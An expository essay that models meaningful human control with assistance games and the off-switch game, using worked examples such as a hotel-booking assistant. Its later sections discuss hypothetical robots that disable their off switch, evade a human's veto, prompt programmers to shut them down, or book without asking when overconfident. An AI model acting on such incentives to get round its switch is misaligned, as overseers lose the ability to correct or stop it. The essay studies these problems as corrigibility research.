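# Assistance Games and the Off-Switch Game as Models of Tracking Human Reasons

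## What it means to track human reasons, and what an assistance game is

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not machines, stay in control of what automated systems do and remain answerable for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers have since built a theory around it that also covers self-driving cars, hiring software and AI agents. An assistance game is a mathematical model from AI research in which a robot (any artificial agent, with or without a body) works for a human whose preferences it does not know. The two share one score, which depends on those preferences.

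Tracking and assistance games come from separate literatures. Tracking, one part of the philosophical theory of control, requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In an assistance game, the robot's behaviour varies with what it has learned about the human. The game therefore looks like a mathematical version of the tracking condition, and because assistance games come with exact numbers, we can check the likeness case by case.

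### Tracking and tracing

Suppose an army launches a drone that picks its own targets, and the drone kills civilians by mistake. The programmers had never heard of the mission, the commander could not have foreseen the error, and there is no point in blaming a drone. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because nobody can fairly answer for the harm. Campaigners and governments responded with the principle that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force, but they did not explain in any detail what such control is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to give an account that engineers could design for.

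On their view, having a person somewhere in the loop is not enough. (From here on, the operator is the person whom a system serves and who can correct it.) An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is one of the causes of what happens, but she has neither the information nor the options to steer it. They instead propose two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The same person must understand both. If the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while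 the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, there is still a responsibility gap even though everyone has behaved more or less decently.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest definition of tracking a reason, which is that the system would have acted differently had the reason been different. This definition is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would happen in a situation other than the actual one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and they use an example to show why it is needed. A viewer watches Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off, and concludes that he has won. In fact, rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two men. Later the match resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's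 belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it is hard to say that she knew, because she would have believed the same thing had Federer lost.

A thermometer, by contrast, tracks the temperature. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) add in *Meaningful human control* that the mercury should not move when the humidity changes but the temperature does not. In their human example, someone who accepts a new job whenever the salary is higher, and only then, is tracking money, whatever she may say about the work.

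So a good record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. It relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A test that used only ordinary photographs would have missed this. Similarly, a robot may always have done what its operator wanted without tracking her reasons. To find out, one has to ask what it would have done had she wanted something else.

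The condition applies to the whole arrangement of people, machines and interfaces, not to the software alone. This matters for assistance games because a machine that has no information about its operator's aims, but stops whenever she says stop, may belong to a pair whose joint behaviour varies closely with her reasons. The surroundings count too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if the city gives such cars their own lanes, so that they never meet cyclists.

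The tracking condition requires only that the reasons belong to some human, who may be the operator, the designer or the legislator. It does not guarantee that the reasons are good. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and sends it to make an unlawful attack for that very reason. The weapon tracks her reasons, and she is plainly to blame. Meaningful control is therefore necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

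Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require behaviour to be responsive to reasons above some reasonable threshold, which depends on the setting. For example, a care robot should react more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They explicitly allow for systems that work with probabilities. A harder problem, raised since then, is *reasons underdetermination*, where the relevant reasons do not settle what to do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. If a person's reasons leave two courses of action open, it is not obvious which behaviour would count as following them.

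### Guidance control, and how much responsiveness is enough

The tracking condition comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when a person is morally responsible for what she does. They wanted to explain responsibility without assuming that she has some special power to escape the ordinary causes of human behaviour, and they based it on what they call guidance control. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012), a chapter of their 1998 book, defines this, as a first approximation, as the act coming from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own became the tracing condition, and the requirement that it respond to reasons became the tracking condition.

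The theory's test applies to the mechanism, meaning the process behind an act, rather than to the person as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Frank Zappa is playing the banjo but would put it down if Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked for the electric guitar, so his playing is responsive to reasons. If a benevolent demon, Jerry Garcia, stands ready to force Zappa to keep playing the banjo should he waver, Zappa can no longer do otherwise. But Zappa doesn't waver and Garcia does nothing, so Zappa is still playing for his own reasons. We can therefore test for responsiveness by considering only the process that actually produced the playing, leaving Garcia out, and asking how that process would have responded to Hendrix. We can test a machine the same way, by holding its program fixed, changing the reason, and observing the output.

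Responsiveness consists of receptivity, which is recognising a reason, and reactivity, which is acting differently because of it. A person can be receptive to a reason without reacting to it. For example, someone with agoraphobia may recognise that she ought to go out and help a person in the street, but still be unable to go.

Fischer and Ravizza require moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity to reasons with weak reactivity to them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate both with a woman who buys a fifty-dollar concert ticket. Regular receptivity means that there are possible situations in which the same mechanism operates and she recognises a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and that these situations form an understandable pattern. If she would see that five million dollars was too much for the ticket but not that six million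 was, something is wrong with her, and recognising the one reason is not enough to make her responsible. Weak reactivity is much less demanding. It requires only one possible situation in which she recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of it.

Fischer and Ravizza think one reason is enough because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Many commentators have rejected this, and it looks doubtful for human beings. Someone with agoraphobia might run out of a burning house but still be unable to cross the road to help a stranger.

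Todd and Tognazzini's objection concerns the other half, receptivity. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His receptivity follows an understandable pattern across thousands of possible victims, and he can act on the reasons he recognises, so the theory implies that he is responsible. But he could not have recognised your pain as a reason not to slap you, so blaming him seems unfair. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that a pattern with this exception is not understandable after all. Todd and Tognazzini answer that Tony would then not be responsible for slapping another victim, Jessica, either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to. They conclude that an adequate theory must at least require the agent to be able to recognise the reason actually present.

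That seems right, and it applies more strongly to machines than to people, since designers often judge a machine by its average performance. A robot may respond to nearly everything its operator cares about but fail to respond to the one thing at stake in a particular situation. It would then be true, but not very helpful, to say that the robot "tracks human reasons" in general.

### The assistance game

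Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask philosophers how an AI system is supposed to recognise a moral reason. Assistance games provide one possible answer, at least for the reasons of a single person. The robot treats what that person wants as unknown and estimates it from what she does.

*Utility*, or reward, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. A *probability distribution* is a list of possibilities, each with a weight, whose weights add up to 1. By a robot's belief, researchers mean only such a list stored in the robot. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible rewards, each counted according to its weight. *Updating* is changing the weights when new evidence comes in.

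Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward she is pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in this technique as a way of making robots helpful. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers from watching people get their morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help them get theirs. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. Someone who simply makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than she would by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare beans are, and the robot would learn more if it could ask what the steam button is for.

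Their remedy was a game in which two players have identical payoffs, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that this was the first name for what researchers now call assistance games. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats CIRL as the base case of the family, with one human and one robot. Formally, the game is a tuple, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The right-hand column of the table below fills in each part for an example from the 2016 paper, in which the two players make office supplies.

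| Part | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | the human's possible actions | make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | the robot's possible actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present one and both actions | the stock grows by what the players make |
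| Θ | the possible values of the preference parameter θ | every number from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter) |
| R | the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
| P₀ | the probability distribution over the starting state and θ | how likely each preference is before anyone has acted |
| γ | a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | of little importance in two rounds |

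Play begins with a draw from P₀, which fixes the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the robot starts with a prior belief about θ, the weights it gives to θ's possible values before any evidence. In each round both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. The state then changes and the next round begins. (In the office-supplies game, only the human's action counts in the first round and only the robot's in the second.) Each player follows a policy, a rule that turns what the player has observed so far into an action, and only the human's policy can use θ.

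Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that nobody has to program in the robot's learning or the human's teaching. Both follow from the shared reward, because both players score better if the robot knows what the human likes. They contrast this with an employer and an employee, whose interests diverge. In the game, the two players can conflict only because the human knows θ and the robot does not.

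"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Under these policies, the human's past actions can affect the robot's choice only by changing the state or that belief, which makes the comparison with tracking easier.

### An update in numbers

In a version of the office-supplies game with only two possible humans, one much prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9) and the other much prefers staples (θ = 0.1). Each has a prior probability of 0.5. These values and the error rates below were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy; the actions and the reward come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

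If the robot had to act at once, it would use the average of θ, which is 0.5. Ninety paperclips have an expected value of 90 × 0.5 = 45, and so do ninety staples. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot would make those.

The human goes first. Suppose she does not always make what suits her best. If she prefers paperclips, she makes two paperclips with probability 0.60, one of each with probability 0.25 and two staples with probability 0.15. If she prefers staples, the probabilities for two paperclips and two staples are swapped. Now suppose she makes two paperclips. They are worth almost nothing compared with the robot's output, but they matter because the robot can use them to infer what she prefers.

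The inference uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old weight of each hypothesis by the probability of what has happened if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 for the paperclip hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the staple hypothesis. Dividing each by their total, 0.375, gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The average of θ is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The expected value of ninety paperclips is 66.6, that of fifty of each is still 50, and that of ninety staples has fallen to 23.4, so the robot makes ninety paperclips. If the human had made two staples, the robot would have made ninety staples by the same calculation. If she had made one of each, the weights would not have changed, because both kinds of human do that equally often, and the robot would have made fifty of each.

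In this game the robot acts alone once it has its evidence. In other games it can ask the human first. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that a robot's uncertainty about what the human wants gives it an incentive to seek her supervision, and sometimes to let her switch it off.

### Reading the game as a case of tracking

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Others have tried to make the tracking condition exact in other ways. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) turns the reasons of the people concerned, such as compliance with traffic rules, into numerical functions and uses them to score the paths a car might take. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) test the counterfactual experimentally. They show a vision-language model a scene in which a car is stuck behind a cyclist and overtaking means crossing a double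 solid line, then ask for a decision with and without a statement of the relevant human reasons. They also vary circumstances such as the time until an oncoming car arrives and how long the car has been waiting. Stating the reasons moved the model's decisions towards what experts recommended, though the model was more sensitive to some circumstances than to others.

In both projects, the researchers supply the reasons in writing. Baum and colleagues similarly propose that an AI agent's operator write out her plans and values in an agenda before the agent starts work. The robot in an assistance game, by contrast, has to discover the reason itself, which makes the game worth comparing with a theory that has two parts, recognising reasons and acting on them. The correspondence that follows is a proposal that no published source backs.

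If θ stands for the operator's reasons, the robot's receptivity is how it updates its belief about θ, and its reactivity is how it chooses an action based on that belief. The counterfactual "had her reason been different" then has an exact meaning, namely that the draw at the start of the game had produced another θ while both policies stayed the same. Keeping the policies fixed plays the same role here as keeping the mechanism fixed does for Fischer and Ravizza.

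This gives a sensible answer in the office-supplies game. When θ is 0.9, the robot makes ninety paperclips 60 per cent of the time, fifty of each 25 per cent of the time, and ninety staples 15 per cent of the time. When θ is 0.1, the percentages are reversed. The robot's behaviour varies with the human's reason, though far from perfectly, and the imperfection comes entirely from her mistakes.

The exercise also exposes a flaw in the short definition of tracking. If θ were 0.7 instead of 0.9, her preference would be different, but even a robot that knew θ exactly would still make ninety paperclips, because that is the best choice whenever θ is above 5/9 (about 0.56). This should not count as a failure to track her reasons. Behaviour should change when the reason changes enough to alter the best choice, but otherwise it can stay the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean something similar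 when they write about reasons that differ in a morally relevant sense, but in the game we can calculate the threshold.

A robot that always picks the action with the highest expected value is unusually reactive. It always does what it believes is best, unlike the agoraphobe, who sees what she should do and does not do it. The contested claim that reactivity is all of a piece is therefore true of such a robot. If it fails to track something, we should look for the cause in its receptivity, which includes what it has observed, how it interprets those observations, and which values of θ it considered from the start. A robot resembles Tony when it gives some value of θ a prior weight of zero. Updating multiplies that weight, so it stays at zero whatever the human does.

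The game leaves out parts of the theory. Nothing in the tuple corresponds to tracing, since the game doesn't specify whether anyone understands the robot or will answer for it. There is only one human, so the question of whose reasons count does not arise. Both players see the true state of the world, which removes the half of tracking that concerns facts and, with it, the problem of the husky in the snow, at least in its original form. Finally, θ is a preference rather than a reason. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), much work on AI alignment assumes that a system serves a person well by satisfying her preferences as far as possible. Philosophers of control would want to know whether the preference is backed by anything that really counts in favour of the act, and whether it concerns only the act at hand or the plans behind it. For now, θ can stand in for a reason,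 though it may turn out to be a poor substitute.

With that reservation, the same three questions apply to any assistance game. Which human reason is relevant? Would the robot's action change if that reason changed? How would the change reach the robot?

In the office-supplies game, the reason is the human's preference for one product over the other. The robot's action would probably change if she preferred the other product instead. Her preference, θ, affects that action only through the two small items she makes, because the robot has no other access to it.

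How the robot's action comes to vary with θ can determine whether the robot is tracking the human's reasons at all. P₀ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, so the two may be correlated. Suppose people with large desks mostly prefer staples, and the robot decides what to make from the size of the desk. It will be right most of the time. But if this human had preferred paperclips, her desk would have been just as large and the robot would still have made ninety staples.

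## Booking a hotel: why an uncertain robot lets a rational human decide

Unlike the office-supplies game, the off-switch game does not let the human demonstrate her preferences. The robot is considering a single action, and she gets one chance to stop it.

A robot with the single fixed goal of fetching coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues responded to this worry by asking whether a robot that is unsure what the human wants would have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

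### The payoffs, and a hotel

The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the act and leaving the decision to the human. If it defers, she either allows the act or switches the robot off. U is the act's value to her, on a scale where nothing happening is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, so U corresponds to θ in the office-supplies game. Both players receive the same payoff.

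| The robot's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the act | Payoff if she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

"Act at once" covers any way of getting round the human, including disabling the switch.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the game with an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Alice's software assistant, Rob, has to decide whether to book her into an expensive hotel. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so if Rob had to choose between booking and doing nothing, it would book.

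If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that the booking is worth more than 0 to Alice and she approves it. The bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, and the payoff is 0 if she says no, so the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The deference incentive, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the robot's best option without asking. Here, Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. This equals the expected loss Alice prevents by rejecting bad bookings, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of −20.

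In Neth's second case, Rob is much more confident, with a belief uniform from −10 to 90. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Even though Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, asking is still slightly better. The table also gives the values for two more beliefs, calculated in the same way.

| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Do nothing | Ask | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
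| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In the third row, Rob would do nothing on its own, so asking helps because Alice may approve the booking. In the last row, Rob is quite unsure how much she would like the hotel but certain that she would like it. It gains nothing by asking, because asking helps only when Rob is unsure whether the act is good or bad for her.

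Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine can normally replace an uncertain objective with its average and make the same decisions, but not when more evidence about the objective may arrive. For example, the first Rob and a Rob that is certain the booking is worth exactly 10 would both book if they could not ask. With the option to ask, the first Rob gains 8 by using it, while the certain Rob gains nothing.

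### Why the incentive is never negative

The same result holds for any belief, not just a uniform one. Let π(U) be the chance that the human lets the act proceed when it is worth U to her. If the robot defers, it receives U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, so deferring has an expected value of E[π(U)·U], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. Without asking, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and it would take the larger. So:

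Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two possible differences. The formula therefore becomes:

Δ = min( E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)·U] )

The first term compares deferring with acting, and the second compares deferring with switching off.

A rational human allows the act if U is 0 or more and stops it if U is below 0, so π(U) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The first term then counts only harmful acts and, because of the minus sign in front of U, equals their average harm times their probability. The second term counts only acts that benefit her and equals their average benefit times their probability. Neither term can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative. If the robot assigns some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad, both terms and Δ are positive. This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

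The two terms are 8 and 18 in the first hotel case, and 0.5 and 40.5 in the second. In each case, Δ is the smaller term. Δ is zero only if the robot is certain, but in the second case asking would stop being worthwhile if it reduced the payoff by more than 0.5.

### Alice and the lightning

The proof uses the fact that Alice's decision depends on U. Suppose a random device controlled the switch instead, letting the booking through 60 per cent of the time and cutting Rob's power the other 40 per cent, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Deferring to the device would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while booking at once would be worth 10, so Δ would be −4.

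Rob expects Alice to approve 60 per cent of the time too. The outcomes at the switch have the same probabilities in both cases, yet deferring to Alice is worth 18 and deferring to the device is worth 6. The whole difference of 12 comes from *when* she approves. In statistical terms, 12 is the covariance between her decision and the value of the act, a measure of how far the two go up and down together:

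E[π(U)·U] = E[π(U)]·E[U] + Cov(π(U), U), or 18 = 0.6 × 10 + 12

If the switch is random, the covariance is zero. If p is the fixed chance that it allows the act, deferring is worth p·E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U] and so can never beat the better of the two. It can tie only if p is 0 or 1, or if E[U] is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike.

The contrast corresponds closely to the counterfactual definition of tracking. Suppose that one evening the hotel is worth 25 to Alice. If Alice is at the switch, she approves and Rob books. If the random device is at the switch, it happens to let the booking through too. Both arrangements give her what she wanted, and no one could tell them apart from a record of the evening. Now suppose the hotel had been worth −25 to her, with everything else the same, including the state of the device. Alice would have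 said no and Rob would not have booked. The device would still have let the booking through, so only the arrangement with Alice at the switch tracks her reason.

Rob's choice to defer also depends on what triggers the switch. A simple relay would cut the power for Alice and for lightning alike. Rob does better to let Alice use the switch but protect it from lightning, because only her use of it depends on what is good for her. Once Alice answers, Rob has no incentive to evade her decision. If she says no, the booking's possible values range from −40 to 0 and average −20, so Rob calculates that stopping has the higher expected value. If she says yes, they average 30, so booking has the higher expected value.

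This is the best evidence that the model captures reactivity to reasons. A machine that merely obeyed a stop signal would pass the first test, since its behaviour would vary with Alice's wishes as long as she held the switch, but it would fail the second, because it would respond in the same way whether or not the signal reflected her reasons.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning behind Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to an older result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of the older result in 1967. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

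Good's theorem concerns someone who must choose an act and can first learn the answer to a question for free. Write e for a possible answer, p(e) for its probability and a for an act. Then:

Σ p(e) · max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)]

On the left, she hears the answer and then picks the best act given that answer, and the sum averages over the answers she might hear. On the right, she picks the best act now. The act she would have chosen without the answer is still available after she hears it, so whatever the answer is, the act she then picks looks at least as good. The same is therefore true on average. If some answer would make another act strictly better, learning has a positive value.

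Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each bet is worth −$0.50 on average, so it is sensible not to bet. But suppose one horse has a three-in-four chance in the rain, the other has a three-in-four chance in sunshine, and an accurate weather forecast is available. Once the bettor hears the forecast, the better bet is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = $0.25 on average. She may still lose, since the theorem guarantees only that she cannot expect, in advance, to do worse by listening.

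Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility in Savage's sense, which keeps the state of the world separate from the agent's acts. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world. Second, learning the answer must not change the situation. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Third, the agent must be certain that she will update correctly on the answer and then choose the best act. She would do better not to look if, for example, she expected a villain to put a worm in her brain that made her believe the opposite of whatever she learned.

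Philosophers still disagree about how general the theorem is. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that it may be false, and that the better advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, gathering information is worthwhile only when it is a way of doing that. This advice fits the hotel case well, because by deferring, Rob makes the booking depend on whether Alice wants it, which the tracking condition also requires.

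### Rational refusal of free information

Neth gives two reasons to doubt that uncertain robots will always defer. A human's answers can mislead, and a robot may not value information because it may not satisfy the assumptions of Good's theorem.

A robot might, for instance, be averse to risk in a way that expected utility theory does not allow. Some decision theories give extra weight to an act's worst outcomes, and Neth thinks designers might well want to build machines that follow them. Such agents sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid evidence, because they give extra weight to the possibility that it will mislead them. Lara Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) describes situations in which the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the likely gain from good evidence.

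Imprecise probabilities cause a similar problem. A robot with very little evidence might represent the chance that Alice wants the hotel as a range, say from 40 to 70 per cent, instead of a single number. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) show that Good's theorem does not hold for such agents under the plausible decision theories currently available. They find this conflict puzzling because paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, but having imprecise beliefs seems reasonable.

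Neth's third case needs no unusual decision theory, because even a robot that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will update correctly. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. She wins $1 if she bets correctly and loses $2 if she doesn't, and she can also decline to bet. Someone offers to tell her how the first toss landed. The information is useless because the tosses are independent, and it would be harmless if she were sure to ignore it. But she thinks there is a small chance, ε, that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy, become convinced that the other side is due, and place a bet that is really worth −$0.50. Hearing the result therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 for Ann, so she is better off not knowing it.

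Even useful information may not be worth having. In a second version, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is evidence about the second. Ann makes a modest bet worth a third of a dollar if she reacts sensibly to the result, and a reckless bet worth −$2 if she overreacts. If she thinks she will overreact with probability ε, she values hearing the result at (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, which is negative once ε is above 1/7, even if she would never actually overreact.

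Neth argues that advanced AI systems will have good reason for this kind of doubt. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines can at best approximate it. Any physical device can also malfunction. A sufficiently capable machine would presumably take these facts about itself into account.

Even if Rob is risk-averse or has imprecise probabilities, asking Alice is at least as good as his other options in the original game, provided that her answer is always right and takes effect automatically. If the hotel is good for her, asking gives the same result as booking and a better one than doing nothing. If the hotel is bad for her, asking gives the same result as doing nothing and a better one than booking. This comparison holds whatever U turns out to be, so it doesn't depend on any probabilities. Risk-averse agents and agents with imprecise probabilities avoid evidence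 because it might mislead them or leave them less able to decide, but a rational Alice's answer settles whether the hotel is good for her, which is all Rob needs to know.

Doubts about updating are harder to set aside. Neth acknowledges that the argument depends on whether Alice's verdict takes effect automatically. If her no cuts the power, Rob does no further reasoning that could go wrong. But suppose her answer is only advice, and Rob assigns probability q to processing it backwards, booking after a no and giving up after a yes. Asking is then worth 18(1 − q) − 8q = 18 − 26q, which is less than 10, the value of booking at once, when q is above 4/13, or about 31 per cent. That is a lot of self-doubt, but the more confident Rob, who has only 0.5 to gain from asking, would refuse to ask at a far lower q.

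Proponents of assistance games could also reply that the first two kinds of robot are irrational. Several decision theorists think refusing free information is so absurd that any theory permitting it must be wrong. If they are right, the theories these robots follow are wrong. Neth answers that expected utility theory permits it too, as Ann's case shows, so this is no reason to reject only its rivals. A more practical reply is that designers could avoid building risk-averse robots. Neth finds this reasonable but sees a drawback, because many people are risk-averse and might want their assistants to act accordingly.

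Proponents can also say that failures to defer would be rare. Neth responds that one failure could be catastrophic if the act is irreversible, and that the aim was to *prove* such machines beneficial. A proof needs strong assumptions about how a machine reasons, which may not hold for real machines, and weaker assumptions that hold more widely prove little. That seems a fair criticism of the larger aim. It has less force against the theorem itself, because the first objection applies to the hotel case only if Alice's answers can mislead or Rob is free to disregard them.

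### Making the robot indifferent to its switch

Another way to keep a robot from interfering with its switch is to adjust its rewards so that it gains nothing by interfering. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it if it turns against people. An AI that was indifferent to the explosion would lack the incentive an ordinary AI would have to get control of the detonator.

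Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, work this out for a robot with a shutdown button. The robot acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the robot acts again. It has one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. If shutdown is worth too little, the robot gains by keeping the programmers from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth too much, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The remedy is to add a compensation, f, to the shutdown reward, which depends on the robot's first action, a₁:

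f(a₁) = E[normal utility | not pressed; a₁] − E[shutdown utility | pressed; a₁]

If normal work has an expected value of 10 and shutting down has an expected value of 2, the compensation is 8, so the robot expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. It shuts down after a press because the compensation is the same whatever it does afterwards. It would not accept even a tiny loss in its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

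Unfortunately, the robot would not accept a tiny loss to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues describe a robot that writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey the shutdown command took slightly more effort, the robot would leave that feature out, because it is compensated for whatever it loses if it is shut down.

Soares and colleagues also found that the compensation can give the robot a reason to press its own button. Suppose the robot's normal utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. The robot could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility *given no press* is 10, and the compensation raises the value of being shut down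 to 10 as well. The robot therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. They compare this to "managing the news".

In the off-switch game, the first Rob would give up any amount of utility less than 8 to keep Alice's veto working, while an indifferent robot would give up nothing. This is because Rob treats a press of the switch as evidence that the act was a bad idea. The indifferent robot treats a press only as the event that decides which of its two utility functions applies, so it learns nothing about whether the plan was any good.

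An indifferent robot, like any machine that stops on command, can still be part of a system that tracks its operator's reasons. It even has an advantage over Rob, because it would stop no matter how confident it was that the operator was mistaken. But the system tracks those reasons only as long as someone other than the robot keeps the off switch working.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about utility would be enough to make a machine accept correction. They imagine a machine designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Rob avoids this because it is uncertain about the right question, whether the booking is good for Alice, and treats her decision as the answer.

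### Which reason, and by what route

The relevant human reason in the hotel game is whether the booking is worth having for Alice. How much it is worth to her makes no difference as long as the value stays on the same side of 0.

Rob's action would change if the value crossed 0. This always holds when Alice is rational and Rob defers to her, whereas the robot in the office-supplies game sometimes made the wrong product.

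Rob responds to Alice's reasons only through her verdict. If she had disliked the hotel, he would have started with the same belief and made the same proposal, and nothing would have changed until she said no. So it is mostly Alice who recognises the reasons. Rob learns whether there is a sufficient reason against the booking, but not whether that reason is the price, the location or a plan to stay with her sister.

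## A robot too sure of what the human wants

In the hotel game, whether Rob asks Alice depends on what Rob believes about her, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose the hotels Rob finds over a year are worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely, but Rob believes the range is −10 to 90. Suppose also that each question reduces the value Alice gets by 1, because she has to stop what she is doing and read it.

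With that belief, Rob expects to gain only 0.5 by asking, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so it books. Booking is actually worth 10 on average, and asking would have been worth 18 − 1 = 17, so Rob loses an average of 7 each time. Alice gets a hotel she does not want four times in ten, whereas Rob expected one in ten.

Rob books the hotel whether it is worth 25 or −25 to Alice, so the booking no longer tracks her reason, even though nothing is wrong with her judgement or the switch. Rob is still reactive, since it would drop the booking if she said no, but it isn't receptive, because she never gets the chance to say no.

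Beliefs are calibrated if things believed to be 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. Rob's belief is miscalibrated because it is too optimistic, but a belief with the right average can also be miscalibrated. If Rob thought the hotels were worth between −8 and 28, the average would be correct at 10, but the deference incentive Δ would be only 0.89, so Rob would again book without asking.

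If Rob's belief contains no negative values, Δ is zero, and Rob will book without asking if asking has any cost or if it has the slightest doubt that Alice will choose correctly. Suppose Rob is sure that the hotel is worth between 10 and 90 but thinks Alice turns down one good hotel in a hundred by mistake. Asking then loses 0.5 on average, even if it has no cost.

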